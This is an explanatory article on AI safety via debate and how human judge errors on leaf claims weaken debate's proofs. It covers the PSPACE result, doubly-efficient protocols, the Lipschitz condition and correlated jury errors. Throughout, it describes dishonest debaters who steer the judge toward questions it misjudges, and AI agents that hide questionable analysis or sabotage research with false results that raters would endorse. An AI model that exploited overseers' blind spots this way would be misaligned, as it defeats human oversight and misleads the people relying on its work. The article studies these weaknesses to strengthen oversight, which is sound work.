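# Judge error on leaf claims in AI safety via debate

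## How debate reduces a hard question to small judgments

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and the developer rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. The two systems break the question into smaller and smaller claims until they disagree about one that the person can judge directly. That judgment decides the debate, so the person never has to settle the whole question. Theorists have since proved that, under stated conditions, an honest debater can win such a debate against any opponent. The proofs take the person's judgment of the last claim as given, although people sometimes get such claims wrong.

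### Answers that people cannot check

Training an AI system on an open-ended task usually requires someone who can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard that is. A person can label an image or steer a robot's gripper towards a block, and the system can learn by copying. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one, so the system can learn from people's ratings. On harder tasks, a person cannot assess the answer even with an explanation, because the reasoning is too difficult to follow or the flaw is too subtle to notice.

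UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a program will run by reading it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices, each with several defensible options, and has to follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then presenting the most surprising one. If the agent breaks that rule, an expert who reads only the finished paper sees the striking result but not the search that produced it.

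When raters cannot check an answer, their ratings still train the system. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that when AI agents do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it, and debate is one proposed solution.

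### The debate game

In the original game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by leaving the other's bad argument unchallenged.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, because the judge might have felt certain after any of these statements and been mistaken. A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would be an enormous tree of points,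 replies and replies to replies, and the debate follows only one path through it.

A single path of arguments can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments only if strong debaters chose it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and where one game between strong players is some evidence about who played better. Their central hypothesis is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They leave it to experiments to determine whether this holds in any particular setting.

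In most later versions of the game, the debaters have fixed roles, with Alice defending a claim and Bob attacking it. An arithmetic example from Barnes and colleagues shows how the rounds narrow the dispute. Alice dishonestly claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To support her total, she has to say how many lie in each part of the range, and because the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. She says there are five up to 10 (there are four), and Bob picks that claim. She then says that two of those five are above 5, and Bob picks that one. The judge now has to check only the numbers 6 to 10, finds one prime among them, and Bob wins. For a range of a million numbers, twenty halvings lead to a single number, so the judge only has to add and subtract and then test that number, instead of counting all the primes.

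A leaf claim is a claim at the bottom of such a debate, small enough for the judge to decide directly. Breaking a claim down to that size removes its context, and the meaning of its words can shift in the process. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater leaves it unclear whether "between 5 and 10" includes the endpoints. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later arguments, then shows the judge any inconsistency.

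### From a meta-analysis to one study

Counting primes leaves no room for opinion at the leaf. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give an example that does. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of existing studies. The plan has four steps:

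1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Pool the remaining results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Use regression to look for the sources of those differences.

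Alice carries out the plan and reports a conclusion. Checking it from scratch would mean repeating her work, so she has to write down everything relevant to each step, including the passages that justify keeping or dropping each study. Bob then goes through the steps looking for a mistake. If he objects to one of her exclusions in step 2, the dispute narrows from the effect of caffeine on students to the leaf claim that one study contains a clear methodological flaw.

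The protocol also required Alice to estimate, for that step, the probability that a person would say the study is clearly flawed. Suppose she estimated three quarters. Human raters then judge whether the study is clearly flawed. If the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins the whole debate. Otherwise, Bob wins. The raters read about only this one study. They accept every step Bob didn't challenge without reading it, on the reasoning that Bob, wanting to win, would have attacked a worse step if there were one.

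Raters take part only during training. Afterwards, in the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people ask Alice questions and trust her output unless Bob points out a flaw, with no human feedback. A wrong judgment at a leaf spoils one verdict and also rewards a way of arguing that the debaters may keep using after training.

### The judge as an oracle

To prove anything about this game, theorists have to model the rater mathematically. They use an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as a function $O$ that maps a string of bits encoding the question to a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A proof may use the oracle's answers but assumes nothing about how it produces them. In the more realistic version, the oracle is random. Each time someone asks it the question about the caffeine study, it returns yes with some fixed probability,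 independently of the other times, as if a different rater were answering. The debaters can consult the oracle too, and this access represents what a trained model has learned about how people judge. Li and colleagues note that all previous theoretical work on debate models human judgment as a black box of this kind.

The second ingredient is the computation that debate is meant to shorten, usually called $M$. In the example, $M$ is the researcher's plan carried out in full, with the oracle answering every question of judgment. In the proofs, a claim $x$ counts as true if $M$ with oracle $O$ accepts it. If the oracle is random, $x$ counts as true when $M$ accepts it more than two thirds of the time, and false when $M$ accepts it less than one third of the time.

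A debate protocol then comes with two guarantees, stated with two probabilities $c$ and $s$, where $c$ is above one half and $s$ below it:

- **Completeness:** if $x$ is true and Alice follows the protocol honestly, the verdict is in her favour with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if $x$ is false and Bob follows the protocol honestly, the verdict is in Alice's favour with probability at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

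In the ideal case, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 0, so the honest side always wins. If the gap between them is smaller, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it. Both guarantees require one honest debater. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that it may be unrealistic to assume this and that the two systems are equally able. Bob may also know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. This differs from judge error because the flawed step never reaches the judge.

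Raters can make two kinds of error at a leaf, and these need different treatment. Random error, or noise, is variation between judgments of the same question, and it averages out over many independent judgments. Systematic error, or bias, is a consistent lean in one direction, which averaging does not remove. Suppose the caffeine study is flawed and each rater independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the flaw. A majority of 101 raters will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the study is so well written that each rater has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and adding more raters will make a wrong majority even more likely.

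In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They expect random judge errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones, for instance where a claim plays on human biases or emotions.

### Two meanings of a correct judge

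What counts as a correct judgment is not obvious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with AI systems that draft laws and contracts, a setting where "correctness is defined by human judgement". A clause means what competent readers, in the worst case a court, take it to mean. If nearly all of them read it one way, there is no further fact for them to have missed. On this view, the judge's answers define what is correct. Individual raters can still make random errors by departing from the typical answer, but the judge cannot be systematically wrong because the typical answer is the standard.

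The caffeine study is different because a judge's answer is correct only if it matches a fact that doesn't depend on the judge. Whether the students in its control group were drinking coffee all along is such a fact, and most raters can be wrong about it.

The protocol defines honesty as predicting the oracle, so it does not distinguish between the two cases. Alice's three quarters is a forecast of the raters' answers, and the protocol checks it only against their actual answers. If the study is sound but three quarters of raters wrongly see a flaw in it, Alice wins by reporting three quarters and loses if she gives a low number because she knows the study is sound.

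Systematic error can remain even if the oracle is defined to return what people would conclude after long and careful thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their results as covering problems whose solutions "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify, but the people answering during training are ordinary raters with limited time. If they fall short of the reflective answer in a consistent direction, their error is still systematic, measured against that answer instead of an independent fact.

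A theorem needs only the first reading. It establishes that the debate's verdict agrees with what $M$ would have returned using the same oracle, even if the oracle judges badly. A claim that a system is safe needs the second reading wherever the questions have answers that do not depend on opinion. Buhl and colleagues treat the two separately in their safety case. They argue first that the trained system gives the same outputs as a slightly perturbed $M$, and then that those outputs are mostly true, which requires the human input to have bounded systematic error "with respect to reality". They are concerned about an agent that sabotages research by producing false results, and the first argument does not rule out false results that raters would endorse.

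*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the same dependence as an assumption behind the theory. It assumes that running $M$ in full would give a safe answer, and that debate is needed only because $M$ is impractical to run in full. In a separate online comment, Irving points out that systematic human bias can break this assumption whether or not debate reproduces $M$.

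Debate also concentrates the risk of oracle error in a few answers. When $M$ runs in full, it may consult the oracle thousands of times, and a few wrong answers may do no harm, depending on how $M$ combines them. A debate's outcome depends on very few leaf claims, often a single one, and a debater who wants to win chooses which. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their model took judges to be "limited but free of error". In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed among their open problems an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. The question is how much of a guarantee still holds when some of the leaf judgments are wrong.

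## Proofs that treat every leaf judgment as correct

In the earliest theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with $H$, an algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem describes which questions they can settle in front of this judge, and these questions appear to go far beyond what $H$ could answer alone.

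### Debate decides every problem in PSPACE

If Alice offers a solution $x$ to a question $q$ and $H$ only checks it, she can win when some $x$ satisfies $H(q,x)=1$. Problems of this form make up the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. If Bob can reply with an objection $y$, Alice needs an $x$ that survives every possible $y$, which lets the pair settle harder questions. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that its state always fits in the memory.

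The theorem, often written DEBATE = PSPACE, is that for any problem in this class there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short. A textbook result supplies an $H$ and a number of rounds $n$ such that the answer to $q$ is yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

Irving and colleagues read this formula as a game. Each "there exists" is a move by Alice, who wants $H$ to return 1, and each "for all" is a move by Bob, who wants it to return 0. If the formula is true, Alice can choose her moves so that $H$ returns 1 at the final position whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can likewise force $H$ to return 0. The winner under optimal play therefore gives the right answer.

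The proof depends on the judge being right because $H$ is part of the formula that defines the right answer and also gives the verdict at the end of the game. If a human judge's verdicts differ from $H$ on some final positions, optimal play solves a different problem. A single difference can change who wins. Suppose Alice has to offer a 100-bit string as her solution, and no valid solution exists. If the judge wrongly accepts just one of the $2^{100}$ possible strings, an Alice with unlimited computing power will find it and win, even though the judge's error rate over all strings is less than one in $10^{30}$.

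The prime-counting debate has the same weakness. Alice lost because she claimed two primes among the numbers 6 to 10 and the judge found only one. A judge who mistook 9 for a prime would find two, and Alice would win. Bob plays correctly by picking the false count at every turn, but his choices lead to the number that the judge gets wrong. Alice only has to place her extra prime on a number that the judge will mistake for a prime.

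Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies, and they don't expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, the debaters' ability could be the only limit on what debate achieves. The theorem also lets the designer choose $H$ to suit the problem, whereas a developer who hires raters has to work with the raters' judgment as it is.

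### Checking one step of a long computation

An honest debater in the 2018 theorem may need an exponential amount of computation, which no real system can perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this requirement with protocols they call doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater does little more work than carrying out the computation $M$ once, the judge does far less, and the honest side still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocols, which are deterministic, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the honest side wins every time.

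Suppose $M$ takes $T$ steps and uses an amount of memory $S$. Alice claims that it ends by accepting the input. The protocol behind Theorem 5.1 works with snapshots of $M$, each recording the full contents of its memory and its position in the computation:

1. Alice states what the snapshot halfway through the computation looks like.
2. Bob says whether her error lies in the first half or the second.
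3. They repeat this on the half Bob chose, until only two snapshots one step apart remain.
4. The judge checks that this one step follows the rules of $M$, and asks the oracle if the step calls for a judgment.

A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. If $M$ accepts, an honest Alice runs it once and reports the true snapshots, so every step Bob can isolate is correct. If $M$ rejects, Alice's claim that $M$ gets from the true start to her claimed end is false. Whatever midpoint she states, her claim about at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob can find out which by running $M$ himself. Each round leaves a false claim about half as many steps, until it covers a single step, which the judge rejects. The number of oracle questions stays constant however large $T$ is, but the judge has to read whole snapshots, so her work grows in proportion to $S \log T$.

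Theorem 5.3 avoids this with cross-examination. Alice writes out a transcript of the computation, with one entry for each step. Bob points to one entry he says is wrong and the few earlier entries that $M$ would read to produce it. The judge reads only those entries and redoes that step. The last entry is the output, so if every entry followed correctly from earlier ones, the output would be true. A false output therefore means that some entry doesn't follow, and an honest Bob can find it by running $M$.

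Both proofs end with the judge rejecting the bad step. If that step is an oracle query, it is bad when Alice's entry differs from the oracle's answer, and the judge checks this by querying the same oracle. The judge cannot be wrong about such a step, because the oracle's answers are the only standard of correctness in either proof. Modeling a mistaken judge would require a second oracle that gives the correct answers, and neither proof has one.

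### Why the proofs leave the judge's reasoning out

Nobody can build a model of human judgment into the proof the way complexity theorists can build in a computation whose inner workings are known. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover, with no opponent. His proof rewrites the whole computation as a polynomial and tests it at random points, most of which don't correspond to any real input. A human rater can say whether a caffeine study is flawed, but she has no answer for a point that doesn't encode a study.

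The usual solution is to treat the judge, $H$, as a black box and require proofs that hold whatever is inside it. A result relativises if, for any oracle, it stays true when every party and the computation itself can consult that oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it becomes false once black boxes are allowed. The debate theorem relativises because the game calls $H$ only at the end, and the players' strategies stay the same if $H$ consults an oracle then. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that UK AISI's alignment team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

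The same paper explains why a single prover cannot replace the two debaters in general. If a computation's output depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier with one prover would have to check all of the answers, since any of them could be false. In a debate, Bob points to the false answer, so the verifier checks only that one. One judgment can then replace thousands, but only if it is correct. Relativising does not ensure that it is, because a theorem that holds for any oracle also holds for a judge who answers yes to everything.

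### An invented example with 1,000 leaves

The following example is invented and not from these papers. Alice claims that a program has no bugs. The program has 1,000 functions, so her claim holds only if all 1,000 leaf claims of the form "this function has no bug" are true, and they are. The judge gets 990 right but wrongly thinks the other ten functions have bugs because their style is unusual.

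The judge errs on 1 per cent of randomly chosen leaves, so a Bob who objected at random would defeat the true claim in 1 debate out of 100. A dishonest Bob who knows which ten functions she misjudges names one of them in every debate and always wins. Completeness measured against the facts is then zero, even though the judge is 99 per cent accurate. Raising her accuracy to 99.9 per cent would leave one misjudged leaf, and Bob would still win every debate by naming it.

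Bob can already get this knowledge under the theorems' assumptions. Both debaters can consult the oracle, so he can find all ten functions by asking it 1,000 questions. In practice he could learn them in training, where he earns a reward for every successful objection.

This result doesn't contradict any theorem, because the judge would also reject the program if she read all 1,000 functions herself. The debate correctly reproduced her wrong result. The problem arises because a single wrong leaf can overturn the claim, so *How to Avoid Debate* proves some of its results only for computations whose output stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong.

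Now suppose that the program does contain a bug, and that the judge sometimes passes buggy code. Alice wants to divide the program so that the bug sits inside a leaf the judge will accept, even when Bob honestly points to it. One version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol gives her this kind of freedom. In the caffeine example, Alice would propose the plan instead of the researcher, argue that it is sound, and then carry it out. Say that the judge accepts one false leaf in 100, that each way of dividing the program produces one false leaf, and that the judge's errors on different divisions are independent. If Alice can choose among 100 divisions, the chance that at least one of them works is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. With 500 divisions, it is over 99 per cent.

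Average accuracy is the wrong measure in both cases because it describes the natural distribution, the mix of questions people ordinarily face, which nobody chose for their difficulty. A debate depends on the induced distribution, the mix of leaf claims that trained debaters put before the judge. In the example, her error rate is 1 per cent on randomly chosen leaves and 100 per cent on those Bob selects. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume in their safety case that human input is reliable enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

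The one experiment in the 2018 paper shows debaters changing the distribution in this way. Two programs see a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, does not see. One program names the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing a total of six pixels, chosen by a search that can test moves on the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge names the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are scattered over many pairs of digits. After a debate, it sides with the honest program on 88.9 per cent of images. The successful lies cluster on two digits, and the judge mistakes 5 for 8 and 4 for 9 especially often. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the programs could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest one couldn't reveal a black spot where an 8 would have been white.

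Both debaters choose what evidence the judge sees, and here the honest debater's choices helped her far more than the liar's hurt. Her 59.4 per cent accuracy on random pixels would have been a poor predictor of the debate's accuracy, and it could not be used to predict which lies would succeed.

### The 2018 paper on biased judges

Among human biases, Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge believes, Bob may fail to correct it, because a debate follows only one line of argument and his may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE theorem that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they leave open whether people are above it.

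The paper lists several remedies in case people aren't good enough judges. A developer could take a majority vote among several judges or give more weight to better ones, who might be identified by cognitive ability and open-mindedness, since these partly predict belief bias. Judges might also improve with practice, or if they are asked what is known instead of what they believe. It might even be enough to identify the questions people can't judge with confidence and set them aside. Voting would do little to correct a false belief that most judges share. Setting questions aside is more promising for the 1,000-leaf problem, but someone would have to find the bad leaves before the debaters do. The paper also predicts that strong debaters will try to change the judge's bias themselves, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and does harm otherwise.

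A judge may also misunderstand the rules. Refuting one of an opponent's points is supposed to be enough to win, because this lets a short debate stand in for a large tree of arguments. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge should declare Alice the winner. Irving and colleagues expect that the judge may be tempted to side with Bob anyway.

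Long debates are also harder to judge, because a judge might be able to follow only three of 100 statements at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score, but people who work this way may make more mistakes. According to the paper, honest ignorance is an acceptable way for such a debate to fail, but successful lies could be disastrous.

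Even an unbiased judge may not be good enough, because many conclusions rest on several lines of evidence and debate examines only one. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works perfectly if the contributions of the parts are simply added together, but Irving and colleagues are unsure that it works when the parts combine in more complicated ways. They propose testing debate on questions where people's unaided answers are known to be biased, to see whether two or three rounds of argument reduce the bias.

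### A judge who runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the judge a limitation that the complexity theorems leave out. In their model, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image. Both debaters know the whole world. Each states an answer for the value of some function of the features, and then they take turns revealing features, $N$ each. The judge starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule on every feature she sees. After the last feature is revealed, the debater whose answer is closer to her estimate wins.

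This judge can end up wrong. If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the debate reaches the true answer. If it depends on $N+1$, the error can be as large as possible. The hard case is again a claim that is true only if all of its parts are, which Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, Alice claims that all are 1, and each debater can reveal ten. Even if Alice is right, she can show only ten of them. Bob reveals something irrelevant, and the judge puts the chance that the other 990 are all 1 at $2^{-990}$. Bob would have to name a feature that is 0 in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but he never has to here, because debaters in this model can make a claim only by revealing a feature.

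Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which the judge's opinion swings with each new argument, and others where a liar raises a plausible problem that takes the honest debater several turns to explain away. They suggest treating it as a warning sign if the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. This check would not flag the unfair question, because the judge reaches the same wrong estimate in either order.

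The model still assumes correct judgment at the leaves, since its judge can verify any single feature exactly. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the analysis, arguing that the opponent would expose a lie and the judge would test it and punish the liar. The judge also starts with the true distribution of worlds and updates it correctly, except that she treats the features as if they were chosen at random and ignores that the debaters picked them to persuade her. She can also be wrong because she has seen too few features.

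Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work and suggest modelling them with a false starting distribution. They expect that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might then become normal. They also mention debaters who find a "bug" in the judge, or who bribe or threaten her. A false starting distribution is a milder fault than a wrong leaf judgment. If the debaters can reveal every feature that determines the answer, the judge reaches it from any starting distribution that does not rule it out. But if she misreads one of those features, she can stay wrong even after seeing them all.

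## Proofs that allow for random error

Two careful readers can disagree about whether the caffeine study is clearly flawed, and the same reader can change her mind the next day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this in the second half of their 2023 paper with a random oracle, which answers yes to a question $z$ with a fixed probability $\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1]$. If three quarters of raters would call the study flawed, neither yes nor no is the correct answer to write into the transcript, so Alice has to predict how often people would say yes.

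### A debate about probabilities

Alice claims that the plan $M$ ends in a yes with probability at least two thirds. She and Bob go through its $T$ steps in order, and each step works as follows:

1. Alice states a probability $\hat p$ that the result of this step is 1, given the earlier results it depends on. If the step puts a question to people, $\hat p$ is her forecast of the share who would say yes.
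2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so that 0.83 and 0.41 give 0.24.
3. If the drawn number is at most $\hat p$, the result of the step is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Later steps build on this result.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that $\hat p$ is wrong. The verifier then collects $r$ human judgments of that one question and compares the share of yes answers with $\hat p$. Bob wins if the two differ by at least a set tolerance, and Alice wins if they don't.

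If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The joint draw settles whether this run of the plan treats the study as flawed. If the choice were left to the debaters, Alice would choose whichever answer led to her conclusion, and Bob would choose the opposite. The sum of their numbers is uniformly random as long as one of them picks a random number and the other can't react to it. The protocol prevents such reactions through cross-examination, taking the numbers from copies of the debaters that can't see each other's choice.

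An honest Alice can now lose a debate about a true claim even if no one makes a mistake, because $M$ may return "no" up to a third of the time. This is one reason the guarantee is weaker than in the deterministic protocols, where the honest side always wins.

### The Lipschitz condition

A sample of raters gives only an approximate share, so Bob cannot hold Alice to an exact figure. She can misstate every forecast slightly, and these errors can add up over a long computation. Suppose raters pass each function in the earlier 1,000-function program with probability 0.998. The plan accepts only if all 1,000 pass, which happens about 13.5 per cent of the time, so Alice's claim is false. If she states a probability of 1 for every function, each forecast is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but with those forecasts the plan always accepts.

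Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on $M$. They call $M$ *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x \left|\mathbb{P}[M^{O}(x)=1]-\mathbb{P}[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \,\sup_z \left|\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1]-\mathbb{P}[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If the probability of a yes changes by at most $\delta$ on every question, the probability that $M$ accepts changes by less than $K\delta$ on any input. A plan that picks one of its questions at random and returns the answer has a $K$ of about 1. The plan that needs all 1,000 functions to pass can have a $K$ of 1,000. For any plan, $K$ is at most roughly proportional to the number of steps.

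Theorem 6.2 then states that if a $K$-Lipschitz $M$ decides a class of questions in $T$ steps, a debate protocol with cross-examination can decide the same class with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest side therefore wins at least 60 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The number of human judgments grows as $K^2$ and does not depend on $T$. The honest debaters' work grows as $K^2\,T\log T$.

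The proof treats Alice's forecasts as a second oracle. It sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$, and Bob stops the debate when his own estimate differs from hers by $1/(2d)$ or more. A forecast that is off by $3/(4d)$ will almost certainly provoke him, so while the debate continues, the oracle made up of her forecasts stays within $1/d$ of the real one. By the Lipschitz condition, $M$'s chance of accepting then moves by less than $K/d$, which is at most 1/150. For a false claim, the proof adds allowances of 1/25 and 1/50 for unlucky samples, and the total is

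$$\tfrac13+\tfrac1{150}+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{50}=\tfrac25.$$

For a true claim, similar allowances leave Alice about 63 per cent, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5.

### Twenty million judgments

With $K=1$, $d$ is 150, and the verifier's tolerance is $1/(4d)$, or one part in 600. If Alice forecasts that 75 per cent of raters will call the caffeine study flawed, she wins only if the sampled share lies between about 74.83 and 75.17 per cent. For this precision, the protocol takes $r=192d^2\log 100$ judgments. The steps of the proof work if the logarithm is natural, which makes $r$ about 19.9 million for a single disputed leaf. With $K=10$, $r$ would be about 2 billion. For the program with 1,000 functions, $r$ would be about 20 trillion, although judging every function once takes 1,000 judgments. The theorem saves human effort on long computations only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt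 T$.

These constants come from the proof, and nobody tuned them to keep the numbers small. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook bound on sampling error, would reduce 19.9 million to about 3.3 million with the same tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean version has different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The accompanying notes, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, list other departures from the paper. For instance, the Lean version counts only oracle queries as time and requires the Lipschitz condition only at the input under debate. Lean verifies that the conclusion follows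 from the definitions, but it can't verify whether human raters behave like independent draws with a fixed probability.

The debaters must be precise too. In the proof, an honest Alice's forecasts have to be within $1/(8d)$ of the true shares, which for $K=1$ is less than a tenth of a percentage point. She is supposed to achieve this by consulting her learned model of human judgment millions of times at each step, which works only if the model itself is that accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems, and they ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

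### Small biases and large ones

The condition is meant to control Alice's shading, but it also limits the damage from some kinds of bias. Let $O$ be the real raters and $O'$ the same raters without their bias. Suppose the bias shifts the probability of a yes by at most 5 percentage points on any question, and $K$ is 2. If the plan would accept with probability 0.8 under unbiased judgment, it accepts with probability above 0.7 under the real raters. That is more than two thirds, so Theorem 6.2 applies and an honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time.

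The protection disappears if people are confidently wrong about a single question. Suppose almost all unbiased raters would answer yes to that question, but almost all real raters answer no. Then $\delta$ is close to 1, however accurate the real raters are on other questions, because the definition takes the largest error over all questions. With $K=1$, the bound guarantees only that the output probability changes by less than about 1, which is true of any two probabilities.

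The Lipschitz bound can be uninformative even when rater errors do little harm. A plan that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns the answer loses at most 0.1 percentage points if raters are completely wrong about one of them. Bob can't increase this loss by stopping the debate at that question, because an honest Alice has forecast the raters' wrong answer and the sampled ratings match her forecast. For the plan that needs all 1,000 answers to be yes, the same error changes the output from certain acceptance to certain rejection. The first plan has a much smaller $K$ than the second, but for an error of this size the bound gives no useful guarantee for either. A bound that distinguished the two plans would have to depend on how many answers are wrong as well as how wrong they are.

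### When panels help

The usual remedy for noise is to ask more people. In Theorem 6.2, any vote among them has to be part of $M$, because the verifier's millions of judgments only measure the share of raters who say yes. If only 40 per cent of raters notice a real flaw, a very precise measurement still comes to 40 per cent. UK AISI also places error correction in $M$, which can overcome noise by sampling enough answers but has to use different questions where people are systematically wrong.

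Suppose, then, that $M$ puts a yes-or-no question to 101 judges and takes the majority. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^k(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

This formula gives the earlier figures of 98 per cent for $p=0.6$ and 2 per cent for $p=0.4$. With $p=0.6$, a panel of 11 reaches only 75 per cent. Condorcet proved in 1785 that as the panel grows, the majority's accuracy tends to certainty if $p$ is above one half. By the same argument, it tends to zero if $p$ is below one half, so a panel helps only on questions that most people get right. The same arithmetic applies to repeating a whole debate: if the honest side wins each of 101 independent debates with probability 3/5, it wins the majority verdict about 98 per cent of the time. Repetition makes the verdict a more reliable guide to what $M$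 would return with these raters, but it does not correct their biases.

Voting also makes the output more sensitive to a small bias. If a bias lowers each judge's accuracy from 52 to 48 per cent, the accuracy of a panel of 101 falls from about 66 to 34 per cent. A plan that uses such votes can therefore have a larger $K$ than one that asks a single judge, and the number of judgments in Theorem 6.2 grows with the square of $K$.

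### Judges who make the same mistakes

The 98 per cent figure assumes independent judges, but judges of the same leaf claim are unlikely to be fully independent because they read the same text, which the debaters chose. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Jurors' votes depend on the truth only through shared evidence, whereas Condorcet's model gives each juror separate contact with the truth. If the shared evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

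Even a mild correlation removes most of the benefit. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$, the average of $n$ judgments varies as much as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, 101 judges are worth about nine, and no panel of any size is worth more than ten. How often the majority is right depends on how the correlation arises. In one standard model, the share of people who would judge correctly varies from question to question around an average of 60 per cent, following a beta distribution. The majority of 101 is then right about 73 per cent of the time instead of 98, and adding judges barely helps. On roughly a quarter of the questions most people are wrong, and the panel fails on nearly all of those.

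In this model, correlated error and systematic error are two descriptions of the same thing. Across all questions, judges are right 60 per cent of the time, but their mistakes fall on the same questions. On any single question their errors are independent, but each judge's accuracy can fall below one half. This is one way to understand what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call a fundamental tension between independence and competence, the two premises of most such theorems. The tension matters more for debate than for juries because a debater looking for a judge's mistakes will steer the debate towards the quarter of questions where the majority is wrong.

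*How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question as well as polling several people. Rephrasing may help more than asking more people, because a new wording could prevent an error that the old wording caused in everyone. It would not correct a false belief that people already hold.

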